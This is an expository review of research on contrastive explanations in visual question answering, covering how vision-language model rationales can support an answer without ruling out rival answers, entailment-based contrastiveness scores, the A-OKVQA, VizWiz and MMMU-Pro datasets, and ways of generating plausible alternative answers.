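# Contrastive explanations in visual question answering: judging whether a rationale rules out the other plausible answers

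## Visual questions, rationales and contrastive explanation

Visual question answering is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image, such as what colour a shirt is, what a label says, or why the people in a photograph are wearing helmets. Vision-language models (VLMs) now do this by taking an image and text as input and producing text. A VLM can also give a rationale, which is text offered in support of its answer. People rely on rationales most when they cannot see the image themselves, as blind users cannot. A rationale can be true, fluent and in favour of the answer but still be of little use to them, because everything in it fits another answer equally well. Such a rationale is not a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason why one thing is the case rather than another. Philosophers and psychologists had learned a lot about contrastive explanations long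 before VLMs existed.

### From image and question to answer

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for how well a rationale rules out other answers. In its notation, the model's input is a pair (I, Q), an image and a question, and its output is an answer a from a set A of possible answers. In a common design, an image encoder network converts the image into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these together with the words of the question. The language model then produces its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the image, the question and all the tokens before it.

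The set A is closed when the question comes with options and open when it does not. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark because the model either picks the right option or doesn't. Open-ended questions are closer to what people ask in daily life but harder to mark, because "sofa" and "couch" may both be right when only one is on the list of accepted answers. In both formats, the model's answer is its prediction and every other candidate is an alternative. When the prediction is wrong, the correct answer is one of the alternatives.

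### Rationales written after the answer and before it

A model can write its rationale before or after its answer, and He and colleagues used both orders. For two of their three datasets, they first asked the model to answer with only a word or phrase, then gave it that answer and asked for the reasoning behind it. Researchers call such a rationale post hoc. For the third dataset, they used chain of thought, telling the model to think step by step and put its answer on the last line.

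A post hoc rationale cannot have caused the answer, because the model writes it afterwards. He et al. hold that their two-step procedure makes the rationale reflect the model's own line of thought, but the procedure cannot guarantee this. In the second step, the model is given an answer to defend, and it could defend an answer that someone else had typed in just as smoothly. Reasoning written before the answer is more plausibly a cause, because every token of the answer depends on the text before it. Yet the answer can depend on that text without depending much on the reasons in it, since the model may draw its answer mainly from the image or from some pattern in the options.

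*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision–Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, by Liang, Rippe and colleagues, tested two small open models, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, with fixed instructions, changing only whether the rationale or the answer came first. On 1,075 easier questions, LLaVA scored almost the same with the rationale first (76.7%) as with the answer first (76.0%), but it gave the same answer in both conditions only 82.2% of the time. Qwen gave the same answer 91.5% of the time. On 70 harder questions, this agreement fell to 82.2% for Qwen and 74.3% for LLaVA.

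Liang and colleagues take large discrepancies as a sign that the explanations have no causal grounding in the decision. That inference is open to doubt, because if a rationale written first affects the decision, one would expect it to change some answers. Agreement between the two orders also proves little. On Winoground, a test of matching captions to images that show the same things in different relations, LLaVA tended to choose the first image. When the second image was correct, LLaVA made the same choice in both orders 98.7% of the time and was right 0.8% of the time.

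It is safer, then, to treat a rationale as a justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, distinguishes an account of how a decision was made from a justification, which shows why the decision is a good one and need not describe the process behind it. A reader can still judge how good a justification is by the evidence it offers, regardless of what happened inside the model.

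### Three datasets

The experiments on contrast in rationales use three collections of visual questions, which differ in their source and in whether they include answer options.

*A-OKVQA* (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022) presents 24,903 questions about everyday photographs that cannot be answered by recognising objects alone. The name is short for Augmented OK-VQA, after an earlier dataset of questions that need outside knowledge. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such benchmarks, illustrates the type with the question about helmets, which requires some knowledge of cycling safety as well as the ability to spot a helmet. In one A-OKVQA example, the solver has to reason that people use a certain kind of cart to avoid walking, so the old man in the picture probably has trouble walking. Each question has four options, ten free-form answers for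 open-ended marking, and three rationales written by human workers. The workers saw the options and explained in one or two sentences why the right answer was right. As Schwenk and colleagues describe the task, it did not ask the workers why the other three options were wrong.

VizWiz has no answer options, and it is the only one of the three datasets whose questions come from people who wanted to know the answer. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, built it from a phone application that blind people used to take a photograph and ask a spoken question about it. After they removed anything private or unsafe, 31,173 questions remained, including "What is this?", "Who is this mail for?" and "What type of pills are these?". They then collected new answers to each question from ten crowd workers. Blind photographers cannot check their pictures, so many are blurred, dark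 or badly framed, and the workers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable.

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *MMMU-Pro*, a test of academic subjects, from an older benchmark, MMMU, whose 11,500 questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks and mostly offer four options. They found that language models could answer some of these questions without access to the images. Llama-3-70B, for instance, wrote that it could not see the figure and then correctly picked the order of the stages by which a virus infects a bacterium. A VLM with the same knowledge could get the answer in the same way and then describe the figure as though it had used it. To remove such questions, they gave the set to four text-only models, ten times each, and dropped every question that at least three of the four got right more than five times. From the rest they sampled 60 questions in each of 30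 subjects. Human experts, using AI models to draft and filter candidate options, then raised the number of options to as many as ten and removed 70 more questions, which left 1,730. The extra options markedly lowered the accuracy of the models available at the time. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 64.7% with four options to 54.0% with ten. Part of that drop is due to guessing being less successful, since the accuracy of random choice falls from about 25% to 13%.

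### Why P rather than Q?

The question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" has several readings. Someone may want to know why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth rather than Michael opened it. Miller uses this example to illustrate the finding that people who ask "why P?" nearly always mean "why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unsaid. He thinks most AI researchers had overlooked this finding. P, which happened, is called the fact, and Q, the questioner's alternative that did not happen, is called the foil.

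Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, and the answer is "because she was hot". This explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is equally a reason to do either. The answer is true and names a real cause of what she did, whichever foil is used. To address the air-conditioning foil, an answer would have to name something that favours the door in particular, perhaps that she wanted fresh air.

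The best-known philosophical account of how to answer "why P rather than Q?" is the Difference Condition, which the philosopher of science Peter Lipton set out in 1990 in *Contrastive Explanation*. As *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) reports it, the answer must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q, which is whatever led up to Q's failing to happen. Suppose Neil and Mary ate the same meal in the same restaurant and only Neil fell ill. The meal may well have caused his illness, but it cannot explain why Neil rather than Mary got food poisoning. The explanation must cite something that happened to Neil and has no counterpart in Mary's case.

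On a rival account from the philosopher David Lewis, one explains why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. His friendships at Monash do not explain the choice, because he had good friends at Oxford too, and friendship would have been a cause of his going there if he had gone. The invitation from Monash does explain it, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, replies by supposing that Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash, because the Oxford invitation offsets it. Similarly, a detail in a rationale can belong to one answer alone and still fail to decide between two, if the other answer has a detail of the same weight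 in its favor.

Lipton lists several gaps in his own condition. He has no general rule for which event "corresponds" to which, or for what to do when several differences have opposing effects. The condition also works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, such as Neil and Mary. Rising temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the mercury fell. Visual questions are usually like the thermometer. There is one image, and the alternatives describe things that it does not show, so nobody can inspect the history of the foil. One can still ask whether a given detail would have counted just as much in favour of the other answer, which is closer to Lewis's version.

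### From causes to evidence, and from foils to options

The example of Elizabeth's door also differs from a question about a photograph because Elizabeth's being hot is a cause of the event, while the details in a rationale are mostly evidence for a belief. Lipton distinguishes causes from evidence. A star's speed of recession explains the red shift in its light, and the red shift is part of the evidence for that speed. When a VLM cites a number on a cake to support the answer "birthday", the number is evidence, like the red shift, and not a cause of the birthday. Applying the idea of contrast to rationales therefore keeps the comparison of fact and foil but replaces Lipton's causes with evidence.

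*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) applies contrastive explanation to causes, examining which parts of a text led a classifier to one label rather than another. In its example, a classifier labels a man a dentist based on a short biography, which says he works at a medical centre and specialises in oral and maxillofacial surgery. The medical centre is a fair reason for "dentist rather than accountant" but not for "dentist rather than surgeon", which depends on the word "oral". To find what the classifier itself used, Jacovi and colleagues isolated the part of its internal representation that separates the two labels, and measured how its preference between them shifted when they removed a feature. Scoring a written rationale is a more modest task than studying the model's workings, because it assesses only what the text as written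 supports.

In conversation, people often have to guess the foil. Miller notes that Elizabeth's door may have infinitely many possible foils, and that people infer the intended one from tone and context. Jacovi and colleagues point out that an AI system's explanation may address a different foil from the one the reader has in mind. Philosophers also dispute whether every why-question has a foil. Multiple choice makes both problems much smaller, because the foils are the other options listed with the question. An A-OKVQA question has one fact and three foils, while an MMMU-Pro question may have nine foils.

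A rationale also has less to explain when the answer options are printed. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, gives Lipton's example of going to see the play *Jumpers* one evening. Lipton's taste for contemporary plays does not explain why he went out, but it does explain why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, because the contrastive question presupposes that he went to one or the other. Being in the mood for a philosophical play would not explain the choice, since both plays are philosophical. When a question comes with a list of options, we can likewise assume that one of them is right, and the rationale need only show which. Miller gives an example close to a visual question. To explain why a program labelled an image "beetle" instead of "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs, without mentioning wings or stingers. If "bee" had been among the options, six legs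 would not have been enough, because bees have six legs too.

Open-ended questions don't come with a list of foils, the alternative answers a rationale should rule out, although their wording sometimes includes them. For example, one VizWiz user asked whether an air conditioner was on fan, dehumidifier or air conditioning. A question like "What is this?" includes no foils, so anyone judging whether the rationale is contrastive must first find some plausible alternatives.

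Liang and colleagues use as an illustration an A-OKVQA question whose picture shows a cake with the number 30 on it. The expected reasoning is that numbers on cakes usually give someone's age, so the party is for a thirtieth birthday. This rationale is good against "Christmas" or "graduation" but weak against "wedding anniversary", since couples celebrate thirty years too. Ruling out an anniversary would take another detail from the picture, perhaps a single name in the icing. A discriminating detail is one that fits one candidate answer and not another. Judging a rationale for contrast means looking for such details in it and asking whether it distinguishes between the given options.

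## Why a correct-looking rationale can leave other answers open

### The clock photo

He and colleagues open with a photograph of a building with a clock on its side. The question is "What period of the day does this photo reflect?" and the options are morning, noon, afternoon and dawn. The model answers "noon", but the right answer is "afternoon". Its rationale is that the sun is at its highest point in the sky, the clock on the building indicates the time of day, and the light and shadows suggest a sun at its peak.

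Someone who cannot see the photograph may well find this rationale convincing, because it mentions the things a careful observer would look at. But it omits the time on the clock, the one detail that would settle the question.

He and colleagues measured how far the text supports each option. They first replaced the answer words with a blank, so that the word "noon" could not count as support by itself. An entailment model, a language model that predicts whether one text supports another, then gave each option an entailment probability between 0 and 1. "Noon" got 0.98, "afternoon" 0.72 and "morning" 0.01. The model scores each option separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 1 and two options can both score high. The contrastiveness score is the predicted answer's share of the total, here 0.57.

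The figure of 0.72 is open to dispute. Strictly speaking, the sun is at its highest point only at noon, so the text should count against "afternoon". The entailment model's output evidently reflects a looser reading, which a human reader might share because the sun is still high at one o'clock. The VLM also hallucinated the detail about the sun. Without it, the rationale mentions only daylight and a clock whose time is not given, which fit "afternoon" as well as "noon".

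### Support and discrimination

A detail supports an answer if it makes that answer more likely, and it discriminates between two answers if it makes one more likely relative to the other. The usual measure of discrimination is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the detail if one answer is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. Multiplying the old odds between the two answers by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

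Evidence can support an answer without distinguishing it from every other plausible answer, as some made-up numbers for the clock photo show. Suppose the four options start out equally likely, at 25% each, and the photo shows bright daylight, which has a probability of 0.9 in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, but only 0.1 at dawn. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "noon" rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1), or about 32%, so the daylight supports "noon". But "morning" and "afternoon" also rise to 32%, and the likelihood ratio between any two of these three options is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. The daylight only makes "dawn" unlikely, at about 4%. The presence of the clock doesn't change any of the probabilities, because a building has its clock at all hours and the ratio is therefore 1 for every pair of options.

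Now suppose the hands show three o'clock. This reading might have a probability of 0.01 in a photo taken at noon, because the clock would have to be wrong, and 0.2 in a photo taken in the afternoon. The ratio is 20, so the odds go from even to 20 to 1 in favour of "afternoon".

If the details are independent, their ratios multiply. A rationale can therefore include a dozen details that each have a ratio of 1 and still leave the odds even. This is one reason a long, detailed rationale may be no more useful than a short one.

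Whether a detail rules out an alternative depends on the alternative. The beetle's six legs, for example, rule out a spider but not a bee. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) made heat maps of the parts of an image that separate a classifier's chosen class from another class. They computed these maps from how the network would have to change to give the other class instead. For a dog that the network labelled a bull mastiff, the map highlights the face when the other class is "golf ball", "minibus" or most of the network's other 998 classes. When the other class is "boxer", a similar breed, the map highlights the snout.

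### Four kinds of failure

The rationale for the clock photo leaves out the deciding detail, which is where the hands point. If they had pointed to twelve, the answer would have been right, but the rationale would still have given the reader no good reason to prefer it to "afternoon".

A rationale can cite a relevant detail that fits several of the answers. In an example from He and colleagues, the question about a picture was "What is the descriptive word for this surface?" and the options were barren, crowded, minimalist and empty. LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "empty", but the right answer was "crowded". Its rationale was that there were no other objects on the surface, which made the space minimalist and uncluttered. Even if that had been true, it would not have ruled out "barren" or "minimalist", and the rationale itself describes the space as minimalist. A rationale for a correct answer can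 have the same fault. When a classifier correctly recognised a spoonbill, an ordinary heat map, which Prabhushankar and colleagues used for comparison, highlighted the bird's body shape and colour, but flamingos are pink too. The neck distinguishes the two birds because a flamingo's is longer and S-shaped, and the map for "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" highlighted the neck.

A rationale can also rely on general knowledge instead of what the image shows. Asked whether the white substance on some cupcakes was butter, mayo, ice cream or icing, LLaVA correctly chose "icing". It explained that icing is a common topping for cupcakes and a common ingredient in the recipes. It mentioned the image only to report three cupcakes "with icing on top", which assumes the answer. A person could have written nearly all of this from the question alone, and it would read just as well if the topping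 were mayonnaise. When a VizWiz user asked what was in a bottle, LLaVA answered "spices" and explained that people use spices to season food and add flavour. The bottle held bacon bits, which people use for the same purpose. A-OKVQA questions require general knowledge, so a rationale isn't wrong to use it, but that knowledge has to connect something visible with the answer.

Finally, a rationale may only restate the answer. A VizWiz user asked what colour some pants were, and LLaVA correctly answered "pink". Its rationale was that the man was wearing pink pyjamas, an unusual choice for a casual setting. Without the word "pink", nothing in that rationale bears on colour, and its contrastiveness score against "blue", "red" and "green" was 0.073. There may be no further evidence to cite, because people simply see a colour. The score is right in that the text gives the reader no evidence, but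 it doesn't mean the pants were some other colour.

The answers about the spoonbill, the icing and the pants were all correct, but contrast is a property of the rationale. A model can give a correct answer with a poor rationale when it recognises something without describing how it did so, or when it guesses well.

### Finding a gap without knowing what is missing

A reader who has only the text will struggle to notice an omission. As He and colleagues point out, if the rationale for "noon" had not mentioned a clock, the reader would not know that there was one, let alone that the time it showed mattered. Checking for omissions directly would require a list of the relevant details, and anyone who could write that list would already know how to answer the question.

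Their solution is to check for missing details indirectly. A rationale with all the relevant details would rule out the other plausible answers, so if another answer still has support, a relevant detail is probably missing, and nobody needs to know which one. In the clock photo, the 0.72 for "afternoon" suggests that something is missing, even to someone who hasn't thought about the clock's hands.

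This argument has a valid form: if A then B; not B; therefore not A. But the premise "if A then B" can be false. Two options, perhaps "barren" and "empty", may overlap so much in meaning that no detail could separate them. The photograph may also be too blurred to contain a deciding detail, in which case the model omitted nothing. The entailment model may also classify the text wrongly. An open alternative is therefore a good reason to suspect a gap in the rationale, but it does not prove one.

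Inferring that a rationale is complete because the alternatives are closed is a fallacy (affirming the consequent). He and colleagues come close to it when they write that a high score indicates that the rationale identifies visual cues that eliminate the alternatives. Their icing example is a counterexample, because the rationale has a contrastiveness score of 0.996, almost the maximum, but describes no visible feature of the icing. The entailment model presumably gave low scores to butter, mayonnaise and ice cream because general knowledge makes them unlikely on a cupcake. A false detail can also close alternatives. If the clock rationale had included the false detail that the hands pointed to twelve, "afternoon" would have lost nearly all its support, and the reader would have been worse off than before.

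A low score is more informative about the rationale than a high one. Readers can follow up a low score by looking for what would distinguish the remaining answers, but with a high score they still need to find out what ruled out the alternatives and whether it is in the image.

### Three text-only scores

He and colleagues compared their score with three others developed for explanations of text-only models. Each runs from 0 to 1. They wrote their own versions of the first two, which may differ from the originals.

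Simulatability measures how well the rationale supports the model's answer. A program replaces the predicted answer in the rationale with a blank, and a language model combines the question and the answer into a statement, for example that the photo reflects noon. The entailment model then estimates the probability that the rationale supports this statement. The clock rationale gets 0.98 because it describes the sun at its highest point, which is practically the definition of noon. The measure scores only the predicted answer, so it doesn't show that the same rationale would get 0.72 for "afternoon".

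Informativeness measures whether the rationale adds anything to the answer. GPT-4o splits the rationale into separate pieces of information and discards those that mean the same as the statement. The score is 1 if at least one piece is left and 0 otherwise. The remark about the clock is enough to earn the rationale 1.00, with or without the time. In the prompt's worked example, a comment that the other options "do not seem to be relevant" counts as new information, so a rationale could get full marks on this measure for dismissing the alternatives without giving any reason.

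The commonsense plausibility score comes from Vera, an existing model that estimates whether a statement agrees with everyday knowledge. The clock rationale gets 0.88. It is true that the sun is highest around noon, that clocks indicate the time, and that shadows depend on the position of the sun. But Vera has no access to the image, so it cannot detect that these general truths do not describe this photograph.

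All three calculations leave out both the image and the alternatives. The table gives the scores for the five examples from He and colleagues.

| Subject of the question | Model's answer | Correct answer | Simulatability | Informativeness | Plausibility | Contrastiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | noon | afternoon | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Surface | empty | crowded | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
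| Bottle | spices | bacon bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Cupcakes | icing | icing | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Pants | pink | pink | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

In these examples, the wrong answers have higher simulatability and plausibility than the right ones, and informativeness is the same throughout. Five selected cases cannot show how often this happens, but they show that a rationale can do well on all three scores without ruling out a rival answer.

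### Arguing against the options by name

A rationale can rule out an alternative either by citing a detail incompatible with it or by naming it and arguing against it. "The clock shows three and it is light outside" rules out morning, noon and dawn without mentioning them. He et al. accepted both methods when they asked human experts to judge contrastiveness, requiring either a strong argument for the chosen answer or strong arguments against the others. Naming the options helps a reader who has a particular alternative in mind, but a rationale can easily name an option without arguing against it.

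*Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021) combines the two methods. Its explanations name both answers and the attribute on which they differ. In one example, a person has peanuts and raisins, wants something sweeter, and eats one of the two. The explanation for "raisins" is that peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet. People often explain their answers this way too. In a pilot study, ten people explained their answers to 100 commonsense questions, with no instructions about form. They explicitly contrasted the two options in 76% of cases on one set of questions and 64% on another.

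Swapping the two names in an explanation of this form also tests whether it discriminates between the answers. If raisins were salty and peanuts sweet, the person would more likely have eaten the peanuts. Paranjape and colleagues showed people swapped explanations and asked them to suppose that these were true. People then judged the other answer more likely than before in 66.9% of cases on the first set and 59.4% on the second. An explanation that gave both foods the same property would fail the test, because swapping the names would change nothing.

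Language models used to be poor at arguing against an option. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Falcon on common sense and science questions, each reduced to two options. Identifying the wrong option out of two also identifies the right one, but on all four sets of questions every model was less accurate when asked for the wrong option, and the smaller models often did worse than chance. On questions about social situations, GPT-3.5's choices in the two tasks agreed only 76.2% of the time when it reasoned step by step, compared with 95.2% when it repeated the task of picking the right answer. Many of the faulty rationales argued that an option was correct when the model had been told to show that it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues suspected that the training data contained far more explanations of right answers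 than of wrong ones.

Those models are now several generations old, and the best text models have largely closed the gap on easy questions. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) asked 31 models to list every option they believed was wrong. A model's score on a question was the share of the wrong options it listed, or zero if it also listed the right answer. On grade-school science questions, GPT-5 scored 0.973, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 0.980. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped further, from 0.981 to 0.904, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.885 to 0.142. The two measures are not equivalent, because elimination gives partial credit and a model loses marks for each wrong option it leaves out. Llama's low score reflects listing too few options as well as mistakes about which ones are wrong.

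The results with images are less encouraging, though they come from small models. *MM-PoE* (Chakrabarty and Pal, 2024) made models discard every option with a below-average score and then choose from the rest. Accuracy on four-option questions was between 26.5% and 28.2%, hardly better than guessing. The method produced no written arguments.

Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, told two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL 2.5-8B, to reject three of four descriptions of a bird or a dog and took the remaining one as the answer. When the four descriptions were long and of equal length, this lowered both models' accuracy on every set. The largest drop was Qwen's on birds without species names, from 64.9% to 52.8%. The paper slightly overstates the result when it says that rejection "consistently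 degrades" performance, because Qwen improved from 26.6% to 31.4% on the same birds when the correct description was shorter than the others. The models' reasons for rejecting descriptions sounded plausible but often had no basis in the image or the text. A reader should therefore credit a rejection only if it cites something visible that is incompatible with the option.

The same two models also often failed to recognize when no description was right. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues replaced the correct description of a bird with "none of the above", Qwen chose this option only 3.2% of the time and InternVL 17.7%, again with long descriptions and no species names. In an easy version of the test on dogs, where the wrong options were unrelated to dogs, both models chose "none of the above" every time. They could reject obviously absurd options but rarely rejected ones that differed from the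 picture in a few details, which are the alternatives that matter most in judging a rationale.

Showing a model the answer options may be part of the problem. According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models that could see the options often looked for superficial justifications for them instead of working from the text. Removing the options from a set of text-only questions about other people's beliefs raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1%. Models without explicit reasoning did worse without the options, so hiding them does not help every model. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over to images, but He and colleagues listed the options again when they asked for rationales on A-OKVQA, which may have influenced those rationales in the same way.

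## Choosing the alternatives to compare against

A contrastiveness score depends on the alternatives as much as on the rationale. The rationale for the clock photo scored only 0.57 because it also strongly supported "afternoon". Without that option, it would have scored about 0.99. Readers therefore need to know where the alternatives came from to interpret the score.

### Options supplied with the question

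The simplest source of alternatives is the dataset. Crowd workers wrote A-OKVQA's answer options along with its questions. Schwenk and colleagues set several requirements for the questions and had three other workers screen each one, but they describe no comparable rules for the wrong options, which the literature on testing calls distractors.

Many of these distractors are easy to dismiss. Schwenk and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image, by giving it the image and the four options without the question. It picked the right option for 56.28% of the validation questions, against 26.70% for random choice. Adding the question lowered its accuracy to 48.19%. The right option was therefore often the one that best matched the image, whatever the question was.

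Easy distractors make weak rationales look contrastive. One A-OKVQA question is "What kind of coating has been used?" The right answer is "frosting" and the distractors are "polish", "paint" and "varnish". Any rationale that mentions food rules out all three, so a score near 1 would show only that the rationale is about food. He et al. acknowledge that their score may overestimate confidence when the distractors are too easy.

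MMMU-Pro's options went through more checks. GPT-4o generated extra options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and human experts reviewed them in two rounds. Yue and colleagues were worried about distractors that a model could eliminate without the image. In one question from the older MMMU benchmark, a cartoon shows a figure representing the Grange, a nineteenth-century American farmers' organisation. The question asks whether western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists or middle-class managers supported it most strongly. Llama-3-70B answered correctly from general knowledge, and a rationale could use the same knowledge to eliminate the other three options without mentioning the cartoon.

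The filtering and the extra options together greatly reduced the accuracy of text-only models. But a single close alternative, such as "afternoon" for the clock photo, can be a harder test of a rationale than six remote ones. Extra options also affect the score just by adding to the total in its denominator.

### Generated hard negatives

VizWiz questions come without answer options, so researchers have to supply the alternatives. In the first version of their paper, He and colleagues tried generating wrong answers with GPT-4o, found the quality poor and left contrastiveness out of their VizWiz results. The later version includes it, using three model-generated wrong answers per question that are meant to be plausible ("hard negatives").

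The generator receives the image, the question and the correct answer or answers. Its instructions rule out synonyms and close grammatical variants of the correct answer, so "bicycle" is not allowed if the answer is "bike". Each negative should be one to three words long and a reasonable guess for a model that missed some details. Ideally, it should name something else that is visible in the image or common in that setting.

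He and colleagues tested the generator on A-OKVQA by replacing the original distractors with generated ones. They then measured discriminability, the mean score for correct predictions minus the mean score for incorrect ones. They also measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the score, read as a confidence, and the share of correct answers. Higher discriminability and lower ECE are better.

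| Model | Discriminability, original options | Discriminability, generated options | ECE, original options | ECE, generated options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.248 | 0.111 | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.283 | 0.158 | 0.136 | 0.235 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.243 | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.233 |

Both measures got worse for all three models. He and colleagues conclude that the generated negatives make the task harder because they are often closer in meaning to the correct answer. In their two examples, including the coating question, the similarity between the distractors and the correct answer rose from just under 0.3 to 0.58.

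Harder alternatives do not necessarily reduce discriminability. If rationales for correct answers included the deciding details, they would keep their high scores against close alternatives, while rationales for wrong answers would score lower. The drop may mean that many correct predictions came with weak rationales, which had scored well only because the original distractors were easy. It could also come from faults in the generated sets, since negatives that overlap with the correct answer lower the scores of good rationales, and sets without the true answer raise the scores of bad ones. Examining the mean scores for correct and incorrect predictions separately would help tell these causes apart, because only the sets without the true answer would raise the mean for incorrect predictions.

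### Alternatives that overlap with the answer

For the coating question, the generator replaced "polish", "paint" and "varnish" with "buttercream", "whipped cream" and "glaze". These are much closer to "frosting", but buttercream is a kind of frosting. In another question, people are playing with a body board in a room, and the original distractors were "beach", "park" and "store". The generated ones were "living room", "hallway" and "garage", but a living room is a room and, loosely speaking, so is a garage.

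The instructions forbid synonyms but not subtypes, and no rationale can rule out "living room" by giving evidence for "room". More evidence makes the problem worse, because a rationale that mentions a sofa and a television supports both answers better than one that mentions only four walls. He and colleagues accept that ambiguous distractors may penalise valid reasoning.

Human-written options can overlap as well. For the surface that LLaVA called "empty", the other options were "barren", "minimalist" and "crowded", and the score was 0.393. In the simulatability test, "empty" had an entailment probability of about 0.96. If it was similar here, the probabilities for the other three options added up to about 1.5. Most of that presumably came from "barren" and "minimalist", since according to the rationale there was nothing else on the surface. Even a perfect description of a bare surface would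 support "empty", "barren" and "minimalist", and if it supported them equally, the score would be about 0.33.

The right answer was "crowded", so anyone who read the low score as a sign of error would have been right. But the score was low because of two near-synonyms, "barren" and "minimalist", and would probably have been just as low if the surface really had been empty. Without them, the rationale would have scored close to 1 against "crowded", because its false claim about the surface contradicts that option.

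### Irrelevant alternatives and missing true answers

When LLaVA answered that the bottle of bacon bits contained spices, the generated alternatives were "pen", "laser pointer" and "small torch". None of these is a reasonable guess, so the generator did not follow its instructions. The rationale was about seasoning food, and any text about food would rule out all three, so ruling them out is no evidence that the rationale identified what was in the bottle.

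Yet the score was only 0.555. The entailment probability of "spices" was 0.999, so the total for all the candidates must have been about 1.80, which leaves about 0.80 for the alternatives. A text about seasoning is unlikely to give that much support to a pen, a laser pointer and a torch. The most likely explanation is that "bacon bits" was also in the set, although He and colleagues do not state whether they added the true answer to the generated negatives. If they did, it accounts for nearly all of the lost score, and the three negatives had almost no effect.

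When the prediction is wrong, it matters a great deal whether the set includes the true answer. Without it, all four answers are wrong, because the negatives are wrong by design, and a high score means only that the rationale favours one wrong answer over three others.

An example from a multiple-choice dataset shows how much the choice of alternatives can affect the score. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026), an interactive tool for inspecting rationales and their scores, applies the contrastiveness score to the options supplied with the A-OKVQA and MMStar benchmarks. In one question about a cow and a sheep, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that their relationship was symbiotic, when the right answer was competitive, and its rationale also discussed competition. The entailment probability was 0.915 for "symbiotic" and 0.995 for "competitive", and the score was 0.479. These two options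 account for nearly all of the total entailment probability, so without "competitive" in the set, the same muddled rationale would have scored almost 1.

Adding the true answer takes some care. VizWiz lists several accepted answers for the bottle, including "bacon bits", "bacon" and a brand name. Adding them all would count the same rival three times. A good generator may also produce the same mistake as the VLM, and if the prediction appears twice, its score cannot exceed 0.5. Some of VizWiz's accepted answers are faulty, so the negatives in those cases are built around the wrong target.

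### When nobody knows the right answer

He et al. could give their generator the correct answer because their dataset included it. An application that helps a blind person read a label doesn't have the correct answer, which is why it needs the VLM.

It is better to ask the generator for other plausible answers without calling any of them right or wrong. Replacing only the correct answer in the instructions with the VLM's prediction would require the generator to produce answers that are wrong on the assumption that the prediction is right. Suppose the VLM predicts "spices" and the generator can read "bacon bits" on the label. The generator might offer "bacon bits" as a negative, which would be ideal, or avoid it because it is plainly not wrong.

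Another source is the VLM's own runner-up answers, collected by sampling its answer several times or by taking the next most probable ones. The model came close to giving these answers, so they are rarely as implausible as a pen in a spice bottle. For the clock photo, they might well include "afternoon". But when a model is confidently wrong, the correct answer may not be among them. Repeated samples may also differ only in wording, as "sofa" and "couch" do. Answers from a second VLM help with the first problem if the two models do not make the same mistakes.

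Recent distractor generators also use actual mistakes. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) trains a generator on records of the wrong options that students chose, so that it learns to produce common errors more often than rare ones. *SIEVES* (2026), which studies when a VLM should decline to answer, applies a similar idea to images. Its distractor generator receives a close-up of the relevant part of the picture and, where available, a wrong answer that a model gave. The close-up should help keep the alternatives near the detail that decides the question. Both methods still start from the correct answer, but either kind of error record could be collected in advance and used on unlabelled questions of the same type.

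*Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a method that bases distractors on five types of error: concepts, reasoning, visual interpretation, data processing and bias in the question. Models propose distractors for each type, with a reason for including each one. A reviewing model assesses the proposals, and a selecting model picks the most difficult. The reasons given for the distractors would help in judging a rationale, because knowing what mistake leads to an alternative makes it easier to see which visible detail would rule it out.

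Benchmark designers want distractors that fool models, but maximising difficulty is risky because it can favour distractors that are arguably correct. *AgentVQA* (2026) therefore requires its hard negatives to be plausible but unambiguously incorrect. They include near misses and related things, such as "mobile" when the answer is "tablet".

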